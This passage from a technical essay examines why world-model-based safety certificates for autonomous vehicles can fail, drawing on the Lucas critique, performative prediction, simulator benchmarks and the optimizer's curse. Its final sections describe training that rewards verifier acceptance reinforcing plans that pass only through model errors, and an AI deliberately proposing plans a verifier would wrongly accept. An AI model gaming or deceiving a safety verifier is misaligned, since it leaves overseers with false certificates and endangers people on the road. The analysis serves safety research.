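where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's actions, ε is a random shock and b is a set of fixed numbers describing how people behave. Lucas objected that b is not fixed. People decide how much to spend or produce partly on the basis of what they expect, and their expectations depend on the government's policy. If λ describes the policy, the model needs b(λ).

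His best-known example concerns inflation. A firm that sees the price of its product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are going up. It may therefore produce more when inflation is higher than expected. In a simple version,

output = normal output + c × (inflation − expected inflation)

with c a positive number. While average inflation stays steady, the data show a reliable relationship in which higher inflation goes with higher output. A government that relies on this relationship and raises inflation permanently will find that expectations catch up and the gain disappears.

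Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts were good and improving. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting their equations as new data came in. He argued that this success provides no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. He expected some effects to be immediate, such as the change in people's spending habits after an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the economic trouble of the 1970s his argument explained, so the size of the effect has to be settled case by case.

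Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern, that drivers will become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. Suppose some drivers yield because they expect a merging human to hold firm. Once they learn that the new vehicle always backs off, they may stop yielding. Even a perfectly randomised experiment would then give the wrong figure for certification if it was done before they learned this.

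Lucas also proposed a remedy, arguing that people's responses become predictable when a policy is a rule they know and understand. By that reasoning, a vehicle with a fixed, published rule for merging should be easier to certify than one whose policy changes weekly without notice, though a published rule is also easier to exploit.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let θ be the parameters of a model that people use to make decisions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from acting on the model θ. The error that matters is then the performative risk, the average loss ℓ on the data that the model itself brings about:

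PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

The usual response to changing behaviour is to retrain the model on the latest data, which means repeating the step

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E_{Z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. It is then the best available fit to the behaviour it causes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet merges more boldly when its model expects more drivers to yield. Drivers resent bold merging, so if the model predicts that a share p will yield, the share who do is 0.9 − 0.5p. The first model predicts 80 per cent, but 50 per cent yield. After retraining, the model predicts 50 per cent, the fleet merges more cautiously, and 65 per cent yield. In the next two rounds of retraining, 57.5 and then about 61 per cent yield. The share eventually settles at 60 per cent, where the prediction matches what drivers do.

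Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the distribution of behaviour can shift per unit change in the model. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For the squared error in the fleet example, γ/β equals 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A fleet could cycle similarly if drivers stopped yielding whenever it drove assertively and started again whenever it drove cautiously.

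Even if retraining converged, the verifier would have to check the stable policy afresh. In the fleet example, a certificate from the first model would be based on the assumption that 80 per cent of drivers yield, and it would be wrong as soon as the fleet acted on it. The model is accurate at the stable point, but the 60 per cent of drivers who yield there may be too few to meet the specification. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to a model that maximises the performative risk. Each policy used before convergence would also have exposed people to risks that no valid certificate covered.

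Later work has widened the conditions for convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest, reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data distribution depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, and the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) covers methods that train against a set of possible distributions. But a log recorded under one policy shows only how people behave under that policy, so engineers cannot use it to estimate how strongly people will react to another. The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same behaviour, but drivers may treat a vehicle differently in its second year than in its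 first month.

### What experiments can repair

Letting the vehicle collect its own data is a good way to address the problems of coverage and confounding. Data are called on-policy if they come from the policy that the engineers want to evaluate. The vehicle then visits the situations that its policy leads to. Its choices also cannot depend on a driver's nod that its sensors missed, so if the engineers log everything the policy uses, no hidden cue can distort the results. Alternatively, the vehicle could decide at random whether to merge into each gap. After about 1,000 random merges, the engineers would know the 55 per cent figure to within three percentage points.

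However, the driver behind would not yield in about 450 of those merges, so no one could responsibly run that experiment in heavy traffic. Levine and colleagues say this kind of data collection is dangerous in driving and healthcare, and Tang and colleagues rejected real-world experiments for their comparison as expensive and dangerous. Engineers can randomise among merges that leave enough room whatever the follower does, but they would learn little about tight gaps, where the follower's reaction matters most.

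Using substitutes for people in tests removes the danger, but often removes the reaction too. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested its model on a real vehicle by driving a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. This is a sensible test of whether the model copes with new camera images, but a dummy can't react to the van slowing down as a pedestrian might, by hesitating or changing their mind.

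Engineers may not be able to run enough safe experiments to measure rare harms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy causes fewer than one collision in a million merges, they would need about three million merges without a collision. If they then changed the policy, they could not assume that the old results still applied. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues also requires many samples, and the number needed in each round of retraining grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

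Other decisions happen only once, so there are no earlier trials to learn from. Lucas discusses the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962. He says an economist would have to know what rule companies thought the government was following to work out the credit's effect accurately, and this might be impossible to establish because the policy was so new. A world model that covers an AI system's effects on markets or institutions would face many such cases.

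Experiments are least helpful when people adapt to the policy over time. A trial with a hundred vehicles measures how people treat a vehicle they have rarely encountered, and they may treat it differently once it makes up a tenth of the cars on the road. Engineers could enlarge the fleet in stages and measure reactions at each stage, but the certificate for each new stage would still be based on how people behaved during the previous one.

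## How well do driving simulators predict reactions to the vehicle being tested?

Staging tight merges among real people is dangerous, so developers do much of their testing in simulators. The simulated traffic is a small world model because it determines how other road users respond to the tested vehicle. Researchers have therefore been able to use driving to measure how well such a model predicts reactions.

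### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

The simplest method is log replay, in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements while software drives the tested vehicle. If that vehicle does exactly what the recorded one did, no model could predict the others better. Replay becomes unrealistic once the vehicle departs from the recording. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that slows down where the recorded one kept its speed. The replayed car behind still repeats its recorded movements and may hit the vehicle. Such a collision would be a false alarm, because a real driver would probably have braked.

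Replay can also make the tested vehicle look safer than it is. Suppose a driver in the recording braked to let someone merge. She will brake at the same moment in every simulation, even if the tested vehicle has given her no reason to. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn that a policy trained on replay can learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to open.

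Rule-based traffic does respond. Most simulators of this kind use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration by a formula:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its driver's preferred speed, and s the gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. Suppose a driver is going her preferred 15 metres a second, with a equal to 1 metre per second squared and s* about 24 metres. A car signalling in the next lane does not appear in the formula. Once it has moved in 8 metres ahead of her at the same speed, the last term jumps to about 9, and she brakes about as hard as a car can. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that cars in IDM traffic ignore attempts to change lanes, then brake too hard when someone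 merges anyway.

In simulators with learned traffic, a network trained on recordings predicts how the traffic will move next. The simulator carries out those movements, then runs the network again from the new positions, including the tested vehicle's. Each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so small errors build up. Chang and colleagues found that cars driven directly by such a network easily left the road or began to move jerkily after a few steps. They reduced the problem by adding equations of motion and smoothing the paths.

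### How much the choice of traffic matters

The best-known test bed for these methods is nuPlan, which tests planners, the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's path. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In nuPlan's reactive mode, other cars follow the centre of their lane and use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to set their speed. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording, because the designers judged their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model. The simulation therefore leaves out the reactions that matter most on a street with people on foot, such as a pedestrian stepping out because the vehicle has slowed or jumping back because it has not.

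Karnchanachari and colleagues also noted that a planner that used the IDM might have an unfair advantage when the surrounding cars used it too. In reactive traffic, that planner scored 0.76 out of 1, while a learned planner that was far better at matching what human drivers had done scored 0.67.

In November 2025, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It controls only the road users most likely to interact with the tested vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest replay the recording. The planners stayed the same, but their scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes changed considerably:

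| Planner | Method | With IDM traffic | With learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus a learned correction | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | Replay | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two learned planners outranked the two that had led. On a random sample of scenes, the shifts were smaller and PDM-Closed stayed first.

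The last row checks how realistic the traffic is by replaying the path that the human driver took, which presumably worked well enough on the day. The path scores poorly among IDM cars, which suggests that those cars behave unlike the people who were there. It scores much better in the learned traffic, partly because every road user that does not react stays on its recorded track, which fits the recorded path. nuPlan-R may also have replaced one unfair advantage with a new one for the learned planners, which may share habits with the learned traffic because both imitate recorded human drivers.

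Hagedorn and colleagues made a similar change a month earlier with a different learned traffic model, SMART, and tested 14 planners. Nearly all the scores fell, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns. Both studies aimed to make the same simulator more realistic, but planners trained by imitation scored lower in simple scenes in this study, while most of those in nuPlan-R scored higher on the random sample. The results are not strictly comparable because the studies used different sets of scenes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested four planners in eight kinds of traffic and also found that the results depended on the traffic. SMART, for example, collided markedly more often among cautious drivers when used as a planner.

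Hagedorn and colleagues also had SMART always choose the most probable next movement, so that a test would give the same result each time. This is sensible for ranking planners, but a verifier also needs the less probable reactions, which a simulator run this way never produces.

### Testing the reactions themselves

Planner scores depend on the traffic model used, but they don't show which model is right. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the traffic models directly.

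The usual test, called the realism protocol, lets the simulator move every vehicle, including the one normally being tested, and measures how closely the result resembles the recording. Because the simulator also controls the tested vehicle, it can coordinate the vehicles so that they avoid each other. In the reactive protocol, the tested vehicle follows a fixed path that the simulator doesn't control, and the simulator receives each movement only as it happens.

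That path has to differ from the recording enough to force a reaction. To find such paths, Zhang and colleagues took a trained planner, removed its route information, increased its randomness and had it propose 16 paths for each scene. Automatic rules discarded paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road, were mechanically impossible, involved too little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People then checked the remaining paths and chose one per scene. This left 2,636 scenes of eight seconds each. The vehicle mainly changed its timing in 937 of them, shifted sideways in 900 and went in a different direction in 799. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around the new paths, the vehicle collided at least once in 83.46 per cent of scenes.

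They then ran six learned traffic models. The main measure is the number of simulated vehicles that hit the tested vehicle and are at fault, for instance because they drive into it front first. The table gives this number per 100 scenes, along with each model's average distance from the recorded positions under the realism protocol:

| Traffic model | Distance from recording (metres) | Collisions, realism protocol | Collisions, reactive protocol |
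|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.550 | 7.81 | 14.57 |
| CTG | 1.941 | 25.27 | 61.95 |
| VBD | 1.158 | 8.19 | 22.76 |
| SMART | 0.802 | 1.25 | 14.19 |
| CATK | 0.799 | 0.95 | 14.26 |
| TrajTok | 0.827 | 0.99 | 14.07 |
| Log replay | – | – | 98.29 |

All six models react to some degree, since they avoid many of the collisions that replay produces. But the three most accurate models have 11 to 15 times as many collisions in the reactive protocol as in the realism protocol. Some of the increase is intended, because the new paths create conflicts that weren't in the recording. So the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of taking the tested vehicle out of the simulator's control.

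Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more realistic simulator does not necessarily react better. MTR's movements are less lifelike than CTG's and stray further from the recording, yet MTR has fewer than a quarter as many collisions in the reactive protocol. In one of their examples, the tested vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than in the recording, so the car behind has to give way. When CTG controls that car, it stays close to its recorded track and hits the merging vehicle, whereas it slows in time when TrajTok controls it.

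The other comparison, between SMART and CATK, is weaker evidence. CATK is a version of SMART with further training on its own simulated runs. It beats SMART on every reported realism measure but has slightly more collisions in the reactive protocol, about 376 against 374 over 2,636 scenes. The extra training brought no visible benefit for reactions, but two collisions are too few to call CATK worse. Realism is still relevant, since the three models closest to the recording also have the fewest collisions. However, MTR, the furthest from the recording, has only about half a collision more per 100 scenes than those three.

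Updating the predictions more than once a second generally helped, because the simulated drivers could react sooner to the tested vehicle. For some models, though, frequent updates also made errors accumulate faster.

A low collision count doesn't show that simulated drivers react as humans do. In the motorway example, 55 per cent of following drivers yield to a merge that happens regardless of who is behind. A simulator in which everyone yields would get a perfect collision score, but a verifier relying on it would certify almost any merge. The collision count also covers only vehicles, so it doesn't measure how simulated pedestrians respond. Because the tested vehicle's path is fixed, the test also leaves out interactions in which each side hesitates and changes its plan in response to the other.

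### Training in reactive traffic

A policy might still learn more from imperfect simulated reactions than from replay. Yadav and Meisen tested this in March 2026 by training a network to predict and carry out a car's own path in replayed traffic, reactive traffic, or a hybrid in which about half the road users reacted. They gave each simulated driver a hint about where its recorded counterpart had gone, to keep it on a sensible course.

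When the car replanned every second, it collided in 2.24 per cent of six-second test runs after training in replayed traffic, 2.10 per cent after reactive training and 2.00 per cent after hybrid training. When it replanned every half second, the rates were 3.08, 3.35 and 3.10 per cent, so reactive traffic no longer had an advantage. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. At the half-second setting, the collision rate after reactive training had a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points.

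In the first second of each run, training in reactive traffic cut collisions by more than 23 per cent compared with training in replayed traffic. In the last two seconds, replayed traffic worked better, especially with half-second planning. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the simulated drivers drift or become passive after several seconds, whereas the recorded ones stay assertive. If they are right, simulated reactions are most useful in the first moments of an encounter, and a certificate with a long horizon would depend on the least reliable part of the simulation.

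All the tests used replayed traffic to keep the traffic model's errors out of the results. The study therefore measures which training best prepares a car for traffic that does not react to it.

### Errors in the picture

These tests gave the driving software everyone's position directly. A policy that uses a camera also depends on the simulator's images, and *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those images matter. The study rebuilt nine real street scenes in 3D and kept one other vehicle in each, which cut in front of the tested car, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. With two settings for each manoeuvre, this gave 54 runs of 16 seconds. The planner and the other vehicle's instructions were the same every time, and only the other vehicle's appearance changed.

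The planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs when the simulator drew that vehicle by a standard method, from the views in the recording. It avoided a collision in 34 runs when the simulator drew a complete vehicle that RECAST had generated from a single recorded image. With two other methods of generating a complete vehicle, it avoided a collision in 33 and 30 runs, so most of the improvement seems to come from having every side of the vehicle rather than from RECAST's refinements.

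The recording shows a vehicle from only a few angles. Once either car moves differently, the camera sees sides that were never recorded, and the standard method draws them with holes or distortions. The planner may then steer or brake wrongly and reach a new position with another faulty view. An engineer who saw 42 collisions could not easily tell how many were the planner's fault. The same is true of the 20 that remained with RECAST, because nobody ran the 54 encounters with a real camera. *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes similar visual damage in close encounters and uses solid computer models of vehicles to avoid it.

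Generator-based verification can have the same gap in coverage, but more photographs can close it. Zhao and colleagues assembled 600,000 images of about 20,000 real vehicles, seen from all sides, to train their method. Like the runway images, these stay valid when the policy changes.

### Comparisons with real drivers

None of the tests so far compares a simulated reaction to a new manoeuvre with a real person's reaction to the same manoeuvre. They measure the simulated reaction against either the recording, which shows the response to a different manoeuvre, or a general requirement such as not crashing.

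The newest models have the same difficulty. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates video of how traffic responds to a proposed action. For actions that the recorded drivers took, its predicted positions on nuPlan data were off by an average of 0.73 metres, against 0.98 for the best earlier model. Recordings contain no responses to other actions, so the researchers asked viewers to compare pairs of videos, and the viewers preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons. Viewers can recognise an absurd reaction, but they can't tell whether 55 or 87 per cent of drivers would have yielded. ReactDrive also predicts only one set of movements for each proposed action. Because it uses the vehicle's whole planned path, simulated drivers can respond to a swerve before it begins, a fault that Tang and colleagues measured in earlier prediction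 models.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) already pointed out that researchers often simulate human responses with driver models that nobody has validated on natural driving. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) compared three learned models of motorway driving with human behaviour. All three reproduced how merging depends on speeds and distances, but they struggled to varying degrees with courtesy lane changes, where a driver moves over to make room. The comparison used ordinary recorded traffic, so hidden cues between drivers could still have affected the results.

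Experiments in driving simulators avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what the other car does. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) used data from such experiments to test a model of a driver who keeps predicting the other car's path and makes a new plan once enough surprise has built up. The researchers tuned the model by hand on two emergencies, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving across the road, then ran it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turned into the driver's path without giving way. The model closely reproduced when people responded and what they did.

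This is probably the best evidence that a model can predict reactions to a manoeuvre it was not fitted to, but it covers a narrow case. The researchers had to specify which traffic norm applied in each emergency, and the other car did not respond to the driver, so the two did not negotiate as drivers do in a merge.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) comes closer to studying negotiation. It fitted 31 models to people's responses to automated vehicles with set behaviours, such as yielding, and tested each model on trials left out of the fitting. Every model had an average squared error below 1, out of a possible 4, but always guessing the middle of the range would give an error of at most 1. The two highest errors were 0.63 and 0.59, both from models with little data.

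*How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) describes a workable set-up for testing merging. Two linked driving simulators share a road. A person drives the following car, and either a person or a driving program controls the car that cuts in. According to the paper, repeating such tests on real roads is almost impossible because of the cost and the risk of accidents. Linked simulators remove the risk, but this may change the result, since a driver who knows that nobody can get hurt may be less willing to give way.

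## How can a search for certifiable plans find the model's errors?

An error in the world model leads to a false certificate only if the certified policy gets into situations where the model is wrong. How likely that is depends partly on how the engineers arrived at the policy.

If engineers finish a controller, build the model separately and run the verifier once, the controller may still be certified only because the model omits something. That would be a coincidence, since nobody used the model to shape the controller. It would no longer be just a coincidence if the engineers adjusted the model after seeing the result, as Katz and colleagues did on a small scale when they narrowed their generator's latent range.

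Engineers whose controller fails will usually retrain it and try again. Suppose every version is slightly more dangerous than the specification allows, and the verifier's estimate of the danger has a random error whose standard deviation equals that excess. A single version then passes 16 per cent of the time. If the engineers try ten versions and the errors are independent, at least one passes 82 per cent of the time, although none of them is safe enough. Training directly on the failures that the verifier finds is more efficient but has the same weakness, because a change that removes a collision from the model counts as progress even if the collision would still happen on a real street.

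Image generators are exploitable in this way too. Katz and colleagues rejected a generator that seemed to draw only the gaps between the painted dashes on the runway. If they had trained a controller against it, the training would not have penalized mistakes on views with a dash, and the controller could have passed verification while steering wrongly at every dash. Engineers could catch this fairly easily by running the new controller on images they had already recorded.

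In the guaranteed safe AI proposal, an AI may suggest one plan after another until the verifier accepts one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same arrangement in programming. They had language models write short programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough hidden tests. Repeated attempts made a pass more likely but could not increase the chance that a passing program was correct. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

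A proof checker, by contrast, never accepts a wrong proof, so Stroebl and colleagues count it as a perfect verifier. A safety verifier may contain such a checker, but a correct proof about an incomplete model of a street is like a program that passes an incomplete set of tests.

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe but passes. If one in ten is safe and passes, the AI needs about ten attempts, and about 0.1 per cent of accepted plans are unsafe. If the task is so hard that only one proposal in 10,000 is safe and passes, the AI needs about 5,000 attempts, and half of the accepted plans are unsafe. The verifier and the model are the same in both cases. A long run of rejections before an acceptance is therefore a reason to distrust the accepted plan. Stroebl and colleagues found something similar when they penalised wrong programs. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with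 no penalty for computing time, because the problems that took many attempts tended to be the hard ones.

### Picking the best of many accepted plans

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which they say relieves the pressure to keep optimizing. An AI that stops at the first accepted plan fits that idea. But an operator will often want the best accepted plan, such as the one that crosses the city fastest, and ranking the accepted plans can do much more damage than stopping at the first one.

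Imagine that one accepted plan in 1,000 is falsely certified, that the candidates are independent, and that the false plans score highest in the model. An operator who picks an accepted plan at random gets an unsafe one 0.1 per cent of the time. An operator who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 accepted plans gets an unsafe one whenever the 1,000 include at least one, which has probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

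With 10,000 candidates, the probability is above 0.9999. The verifier's error rate is the same throughout, and only the number of candidates has changed.

False plans may well tend to score high because safe plans are usually slower, though it would be extreme to assume that false plans always score highest. If the model includes a child who might run out from between the parked vans, a plan has to crawl past the vans to be certified. If the model leaves the child out of one stretch of the street, plans that speed through that stretch rise in the ranking. Ranking plans by their predicted safety margin would not solve this, because the stretch where the model omits the child also appears to have the largest margin.

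The table shows results for weaker links between score and error. In the middle rows, scores for false plans and for other plans follow bell curves with the same spread, but the false plans' average is higher by a given number of standard deviations.

| How the false plans score | Best of 1,000 is unsafe | Best of 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always below the others | almost never | almost never |
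| Like the others | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation higher on average | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 11% | 30% |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 33% | 83% |
| Always above the others | 63% | over 99.99% |

Selection does no harm if the scores are unrelated to the model's errors, as could happen if the operator ranks plans by motorway fuel use and the errors concern pedestrians in town. If the errors make dangerous plans look slow or costly, selection even protects the operator. If the model is a sound overapproximation, no plan is wrongly accepted, however many candidates the search tries.

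The candidates may also be far from independent. If all 1,000 are small variations on one route past the same vans, they are probably all false or all sound, so picking the best is hardly riskier than picking one at random. An AI that proposes many different kinds of plan is more useful but also more likely to come across the model's errors.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have a name for the general effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is truly best. Then

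V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c's estimate is at least as high as b's. The estimates are right on average, so the last term averages zero, and the first term, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54. The shortfall is smaller if the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. For three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Errors that all the options share also matter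 less. If the model overrates tyre grip equally in every plan, ranking the plans doesn't exploit that error, although the certificate may still be wrong.

When the options are equally good, the only downside of choosing the top-rated one is that the decision-maker expects too much from it. With a certificate, that false expectation is harmful because people will rely on it when they decide whether to let the vehicle drive.

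Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by blending it with what one would have expected beforehand. This removes the bias if the prior expectations are sound, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. To correct a certificate this way, engineers would need to know how large the model's errors tend to be in situations that nobody has recorded.

A model that is accurate on average does not prevent the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example where the outcome depends on one setting, t, between 0 and 1. In one version, the true outcome rises steadily to 1 at t = 0.99, then falls to 0 at t = 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data with t chosen at random, has an average squared error of at most about 0.02. But the line keeps rising, so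 the optimizer picks t = 1, where the model predicts 0.995 and the real outcome is 0. Randomised data would have removed the confounding in the merging example, but it doesn't help here because the model is badly wrong only in a narrow region, and the optimizer picks a point in that region.

Bastani and colleagues prove that evaluating the policy with a second model, trained on separate data, can also miss such errors. Most learning methods avoid fitting noise by pulling uncertain estimates towards simpler patterns, so two models trained in the same way can be wrong in the same places. They also simulated the matching of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment. Evaluation with a model still showed gains of around 60 per cent, comparable to the 22 to 75 per cent in published studies of real refugee matching. The published gains may be real, but this kind of evaluation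 can't establish them. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized decisions using a model fitted to data, 53 used a model to evaluate the result.

Guaranteed safe AI keeps the verifier's world model outside the AI. If the verifier's model and the AI's own model learned from similar data, this separation therefore protects less against selection than it may seem to.

### What feedback adds

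Everything so far would also apply to choosing an investment, but a driving policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects which situation comes next.

A world model might predict pedestrians well when vehicles either stop or drive on, but wrongly predict that pedestrians always wait when a vehicle creeps towards a crossing at walking pace. If vehicles did this in only one in 10,000 recorded encounters, a policy that creeps towards every crossing would make this rare case nearly all of its encounters. A controller trained against a faulty image generator may be wrong about painted dashes, but its actions don't make them more common on the road.

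Early errors also affect later ones. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian will wait, but she steps out and the vehicle swerves into the next lane, where a cyclist is coming up behind. The verifier examined only futures in which she waited, so it never checked what the policy does in that lane. Feedback can also help the vehicle, since a controller that misreads one image can correct its course after the next. But the proof covers that correction only if the model included the situation that required it.

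Levine and colleagues use an AI that learns to copy correct actions to illustrate how errors accumulate. If it errs with probability ε in the recorded situations, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε, because one mistake may take it into unfamiliar situations, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the error rate is ε in the situations that its own policy leads to, the expected number grows only in proportion to Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

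A similar bound exists for policies optimized in a learned model. It limits how far real performance can fall short of the model's prediction, and it depends on both the model's error and how much the policy differs from the recorded one. With a horizon of about 100 steps and a model error of 0.001 per step, the shortfall is at most about 20 per cent of the maximum score if the policy acts exactly as the recorded drivers did. If the policy acts differently about once in 100 steps, the bound exceeds the whole range of possible scores and so guarantees nothing. Real shortfalls may be far smaller, but that would have to be proved before a certificate could rely on it.

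### Whose error rate goes into the bound?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example of how a safety guarantee can take account of doubts about the model. Suppose that, if the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities over a horizon of n steps shows that the model is right throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case the proof of safety applies. If ε is at most 0.001 and n is 100, the probability of safety is about 90 per cent or more. This bound on accumulated error is correct if the assumption about ε holds.

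The errors don't have to be independent. However they are related, the chance of at least one error in n steps is at most nε, so the chance of no error is at least 1 − nε, which is 90 per cent here. But this bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations that the chosen policy gets into.

A model's average error rate on recorded data can be very different from its error rate under a particular policy. Suppose the model is wrong in one of every 1,000 recorded steps, and all the errors occur in tight merges, which make up one in 500 steps. The model is then wrong half the time in tight merges. If a policy spends a tenth of its steps in tight merges, the model's error rate is 5 per cent per step, and the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. For a policy that never merges tightly, the error rate is zero and the proof holds in full. The first policy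 may still be much safer than the 0.6 per cent bound, because many model errors are harmless, but the bound is too weak to prove it.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how well a policy performs that accounts for this mismatch. For each combination of situation and action, they divide how often it occurs under the chosen policy by how often it occurs in the training data. The bound multiplies the model's average training error by the largest of these ratios. In the merging example, the ratio is at least 50. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound is also tight, meaning that in some cases the loss is as large as the bound allows.

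Engineers cannot calculate the ratio in advance, because it depends on a policy they have not yet chosen. They could assume the worst ratio of any available policy. Ross and Bagnell expect that optimization will often lead to something like this worst case, since a model may badly underestimate costs in places with little data, and optimization then favors policies that go there.

Their remedy is to run the chosen policy, add the results to the data, refit the model, choose a new policy and repeat. The guarantee then no longer depends on the chosen policy's ratio. They demonstrated the method with a simulated helicopter performing aerobatics, where crashes hurt nobody. On a street, each round would mean driving among people with a policy whose certificate might be false.

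### Does search need a wish to deceive?

One could object that a route planner isn't designed to deceive anyone, so "exploit" is a misleading word here, and engineers need to worry about rare modelling errors only if an attacker is looking for them.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that optimization matters more than the presence of an adversary. A fault that random inputs would not trigger in a million years can appear quickly if a process systematically selects for the conditions that trigger it. *Optimization Amplifies* makes the same point about probabilities, arguing that any strong optimization can drastically change small risks and errors. In the example with 1,000 accepted plans, the operator only sorts numbers, yet the chance of an unsafe plan rises from 0.1 to 63 per cent. In *Mitigating Planner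 Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arumugam, Abel and colleagues use the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour optimized to exploit a model's errors, and they reduce it by restricting the plans that the planner considers.

A better objection is that a capable AI doesn't have to plan by scoring every possibility. People seldom do. Someone planning a journey starts from routes that have worked before instead of searching for the plan they would rate highest, and might even distrust such a plan if given one. An AI that cared about pedestrians and knew the verifier's model was incomplete could likewise avoid plans that pass only because of an error in the model.

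The risk depends on how much selection takes place. If an AI drafts three sensible plans and the operator uses the first one that passes, the risk stays close to the underlying rate of false certificates. But selection can also happen during training. Rewarding an AI whenever the verifier accepts its plan reinforces any behavior that leads to acceptance, including behavior that works only because of the model's errors. The trained AI may then propose a plan that wrongly passes on its first attempt, without comparing alternatives. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this for models trained with feedback from imperfect verifiers.

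The objection also depends on trusting the AI to avoid the model's weak spots, but proponents of guaranteed safe AI want a verifier so that people don't have to trust the system proposing the plans. If an AI wanted to deceive the verifier and could work out where the model is wrong, it could deliberately propose a plan that the verifier would wrongly accept, even if only one in 1,000 accepted plans were like that.

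## Have trained policies exploited learned world models?

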